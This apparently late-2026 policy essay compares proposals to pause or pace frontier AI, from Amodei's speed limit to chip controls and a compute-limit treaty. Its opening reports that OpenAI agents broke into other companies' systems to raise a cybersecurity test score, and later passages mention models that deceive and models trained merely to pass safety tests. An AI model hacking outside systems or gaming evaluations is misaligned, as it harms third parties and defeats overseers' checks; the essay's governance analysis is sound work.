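The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios. A week after OpenAI revealed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

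The statement alone would not stop training or sales while the government prepared, and someone would have to decide later whether to use the tools. The main obstacle is that an administration opposed to a slowdown has little reason to make one possible.

The signatures still matter because these employees belong to the group that would normally defend the work. On August 4, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the petition and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). By then the petition had more than 1,300 signers.

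### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so they would need government support for some of this.
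3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels of international agreement that Amodei considered. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

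Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators check and report, but the company still decides whether to stop. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a stronger measure, a law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

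In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. The proposed legal wait is four to six times as long, which suggests how much competition limits what even a willing company will do alone.

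### The response in Washington

Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's September essay, although Musk also had a commercial connection to Anthropic, which rents data center capacity from him. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the executives they could slow down without any help by agreeing among themselves not to build superintelligence. But any company that stopped first would risk losing customers to the others, and antitrust law might forbid such an agreement.

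President Trump objected that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted some regulation but gave no details. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails" that would let the country keep its lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for action to slow development but offered no specific measures either.

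OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a voluntary, one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord brings Amodei's first step closer, but it doesn't give anyone outside the companies the power to stop work.

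Amodei's third step has made less progress. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal on October 2, though Amodei has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If competition with China is the reason not to slow down, an agreement could remove that obstacle, but Trump rejected both a slowdown and an agreement, so it remains.

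Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Since then, Democrats have won both houses, so Congress is more likely to pass a bill. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

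How much AI development could continue under the bill depends on how broadly officials and courts would read "precursor". Reason magazine objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, it would turn users as well as investors against a halt. The label "superintelligence" will not settle which systems are covered, since Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use "Super Intelligence" as their official term for AI in general.

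The bill would need to pass Congress and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Its main obstacle is therefore political, since fear of China and the industry's money would both make it harder to pass. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to combine with Amodei's speed limit and would not affect existing products.

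### Targeting chips

David Krueger proposes to pause AI development by targeting the chips it needs. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make almost all high-end AI chips, and that they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and specialized equipment. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips without inspecting every AI company. A country that refused to cooperate would struggle to replace those factories, because new chipmaking processes have usually taken decades to mature.

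Cutting off new chips would not immediately stop companies from training models. They could use the chips they already have for training or inference, so a halt would also need rules for existing data centers. But companies expect to replace servers after about six years, so a long enough cutoff would also reduce the computing power available for existing models.

The main obstacle would be the chipmakers and their investors, who, unlike cloud companies, could not make up their losses by renting out existing equipment. The governments that host their factories would also give up an important industry.

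### Britain's Manchester Compact

On November 30, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 compact would not require companies to stop training models. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions, so each government would have to apply the compact at home. The main obstacle is rivalry between states. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and either could insist on weaker wording. The compact might still be useful if it led governments to share information about incidents, which a stricter agreement would also require.

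### An international limit on training

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would limit the scale of training, possibly for decades, until researchers solved critical problems in keeping advanced AI safe.

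The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about five times. The treaty would therefore prevent companies from training new models with as much computation as even some near-frontier models of 2025, although people could keep using existing models.

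To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Suppose each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time. A hidden group of 16 could reach 10²² FLOP and break the approval rule in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban, which would give inspectors time to find it.

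A council led by the United States and China would administer the treaty, and each country could check compliance itself. The treaty would also restrict research on more capable AI. Interviews and whistleblowers would help expose violations. Governments could respond to violators with sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and require political will that does not yet exist. The main obstacle is distrust between states. Checking large data centers should be easier than finding a weapons laboratory disguised as a civilian institute, but checking what researchers are working on could be just as hard.

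| Proposal | What would stop | What would continue | Who would decide and enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | All current work | US government, with tools still to be built | White House opposition |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Training and sales | Companies; evaluators would report breaches | Competition between companies |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of new models to improve the next, for 60–90 days | Existing products and other research | Congress, through a new law | Fear of losing the lead over China |
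| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, "precursor" systems and advanced development | Disputed | Congress and a new department | Industry and presidential opposition |
| Krueger's chip proposal | Supply of advanced chips | Use of existing chips, unless rules covered them | Governments that control the supply chain | Chipmakers and their investors |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing specified | Commercial development with human oversight | G20 governments, each at home | Rivalry between states |
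| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Existing models and small training runs | US–China council, with inspections and sanctions | Distrust between states |

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Governments might decide to halt AI too late to succeed. Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, identifies 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. The first three groups in the table are technical, and the fourth is political.

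| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Methods of evading chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | |
| Limits on training | | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | More efficient algorithms; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | | | Developing them; releasing them; releasing autonomous models |
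| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | |

All five developments in the last column are technical, while three of the four reversible ones are political. Barnett does not argue for each rating separately, but the contrast makes sense. A company's influence depends on its money, its allies and the law, all of which can change. The supporters of the supersonic transport lost most of their influence in Congress in little more than a year. But if researchers discover a cheaper way to train a model, a government can't erase that knowledge.

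Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, a thousand times the treaty's limit. Developers could train it within the limit after about six years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, or in less than two years if it fell by a factor of 60. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually mean monitoring very small groups of chips.

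Distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites, creates a similar problem. In the earlier example, 16 hidden chips needed four years to reach the limit. A hundred such sets of 16, working together with no loss of efficiency, could reach it in about two weeks. They would lose some efficiency in practice, but companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on reducing that loss.

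A ban is harder to enforce once someone has trained a dangerous model. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. South Africa could let inspectors check its records and facilities after it dismantled its nuclear bombs, but nobody knows how a government could prove to another country that it had deleted every copy of a model.

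The political and technical problems also interact. Companies might use their influence to delay a halt by just five years, but better algorithms could make it unenforceable by then. Money could therefore do permanent damage to the prospects of a halt even if it could only delay one.

Barnett therefore recommends preparing now by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring companies to report on capabilities and incidents, and talking to China. He thinks these measures would cost relatively little and would be useful even to governments that only wanted to slow AI down. He concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes it hard to test the claim that time is running out. His ratings are also judgements rather than measurements.

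### Would rivals simply continue?

The objection that rivals would continue is strongest when one country stops alone. Even Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the agreement would last only until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. They therefore want a global agreement with inspections.

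Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead is worth. A slightly better model might not bring military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

If Bauschard is right, governments may be exaggerating both the benefit of winning and the danger of a short delay, which would make it easier to persuade them to slow down. But either government could refuse to take the risk without being certain that a lead would be decisive. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a long halt by one country, but not to reject negotiations or inspections that could make a joint halt possible.

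### Would a pause destroy investment?

Some opponents expect a pause to drive investors away, so that a short stop becomes a long one. The length of a pause may matter less to investors than whether they believe it will end. If they expect $10 billion in profit from a new model and require a return of 15% a year, a year's delay reduces the value of that profit to $8.7 billion. If they also think there is a 50% chance that the company will never be allowed to finish the model, the value falls to about $4.3 billion.

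Investors seemed untroubled by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it. But other AI stocks were recovering at about the same time, and the company had said that training would begin in January. Its shares might have fallen if it had announced a pause with no end date.

Existing models would continue to bring in money, and a loss of funding need not be permanent. Rockwell, for example, rebuilt most of its B-1 workforce within a few years once the government was willing to pay. But this argument works only for a short pause. The treaty's supporters want a stop that could last decades, and investors would probably withdraw much of their money from future models. The supporters think the stop is worth that loss.

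### What would the extra time be for?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects that a pause has no clear purpose. If researchers don't know what they would do with the extra time, the same dangers will remain when development resumes. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause and their computing power doubled each year, they could resume with a training run four times as large.

Amodei shared this doubt when people proposed a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. Today's models can act on their own, deceive, and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

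Amodei's answer gives a purpose for a short pause but may not justify a long one. If researchers learn mainly by studying new models, they will learn less and less as a pause goes on. Supporters of a longer halt need a different purpose for it, such as research that doesn't depend on new models. Governments could also use the time to install the chip monitoring that Barnett recommends, which would be a measurable goal and would make a second pause easier to enforce.

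### Are companies seeking protection from competitors?

Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that would protect their position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

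Some evidence points the other way. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption, and he postponed the company's own debut until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was still trying to grow.

Companies can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule. The executive who secretly helped to end the Clinch River reactor project was protecting his own industry, but the reactor was still a poor investment. The details of a rule matter more than the motives behind it. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up, while requiring expensive tests for every model would hurt small companies more than large ones. If the government set the limits itself, competitors would not need permission to negotiate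 them with one another.

### Lessons from earlier programs

The first lesson from earlier programs is to act before companies sign contracts. McNicol and colleagues found that cancelled weapons programs tended to end early. Nine technology companies have already promised about $3.1 trillion in leases and purchases. It is too late to avoid those costs, but not the costs of later generations of chips and data centers. However, a law with a future deadline could start a rush to sign contracts before that date, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Legislators could reduce the rush to sign by applying the law to any contract signed after they introduced the bill, though courts might object.

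Letting existing models keep running should also weaken opposition to a halt. Kennedy could cancel Skybolt partly because the United States still had Polaris and Minuteman. Scher and colleagues would likewise let people keep using today's AI, which would protect users and much of the industry's income. But companies could spend that income on lobbying to end the halt, much as continued testing helped the B-1's supporters. Some existing models can also already help with AI research, so unmonitored inference might let progress continue.

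A government may have to compensate those who lose from a halt. New York let the owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant raise its rates in return for giving up the plant, and Kennedy gave Britain Polaris missiles in place of Skybolt. The amounts in AI are far larger. Covering a tenth of the nine companies' commitments would cost $310 billion, and voters who oppose data centers would probably resent paying it. A government could instead rent idle chips for safety research, which would give the companies some income and give the pause a clearer purpose. It could also cancel contracts by law, but that would only move the losses to suppliers and landlords.

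Setting conditions for resuming would reassure investors and make it harder for a company to restart whenever it liked. OpenAI set such conditions for its September pause, but they concerned a specific fault that engineers could fix. A condition like "until AI is safe" is much harder to judge, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about whether it has been met. A government could start with narrower conditions, such as requiring working chip monitors or requiring a model to pass a particular test. But developers might train models to pass the test without making them safer, so independent evaluators would need to be able to change it.

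Finally, the decision should go to someone who did not approve the spending. New leaders ended the M10 Booker and the nuclear-powered aircraft, though Chevaline survived two changes of government. Under most company policies, the executives who raised the money for a model also decide whether to stop training it. Embedded evaluators would be more independent, but they would need the power to stop a training run, or the backing of a regulator that had it. Members of the Congress that takes office in January did not approve the companies' investments, so they have less to defend. But the president, who could veto their bill, has made American dominance in AI a central part of his legacy.
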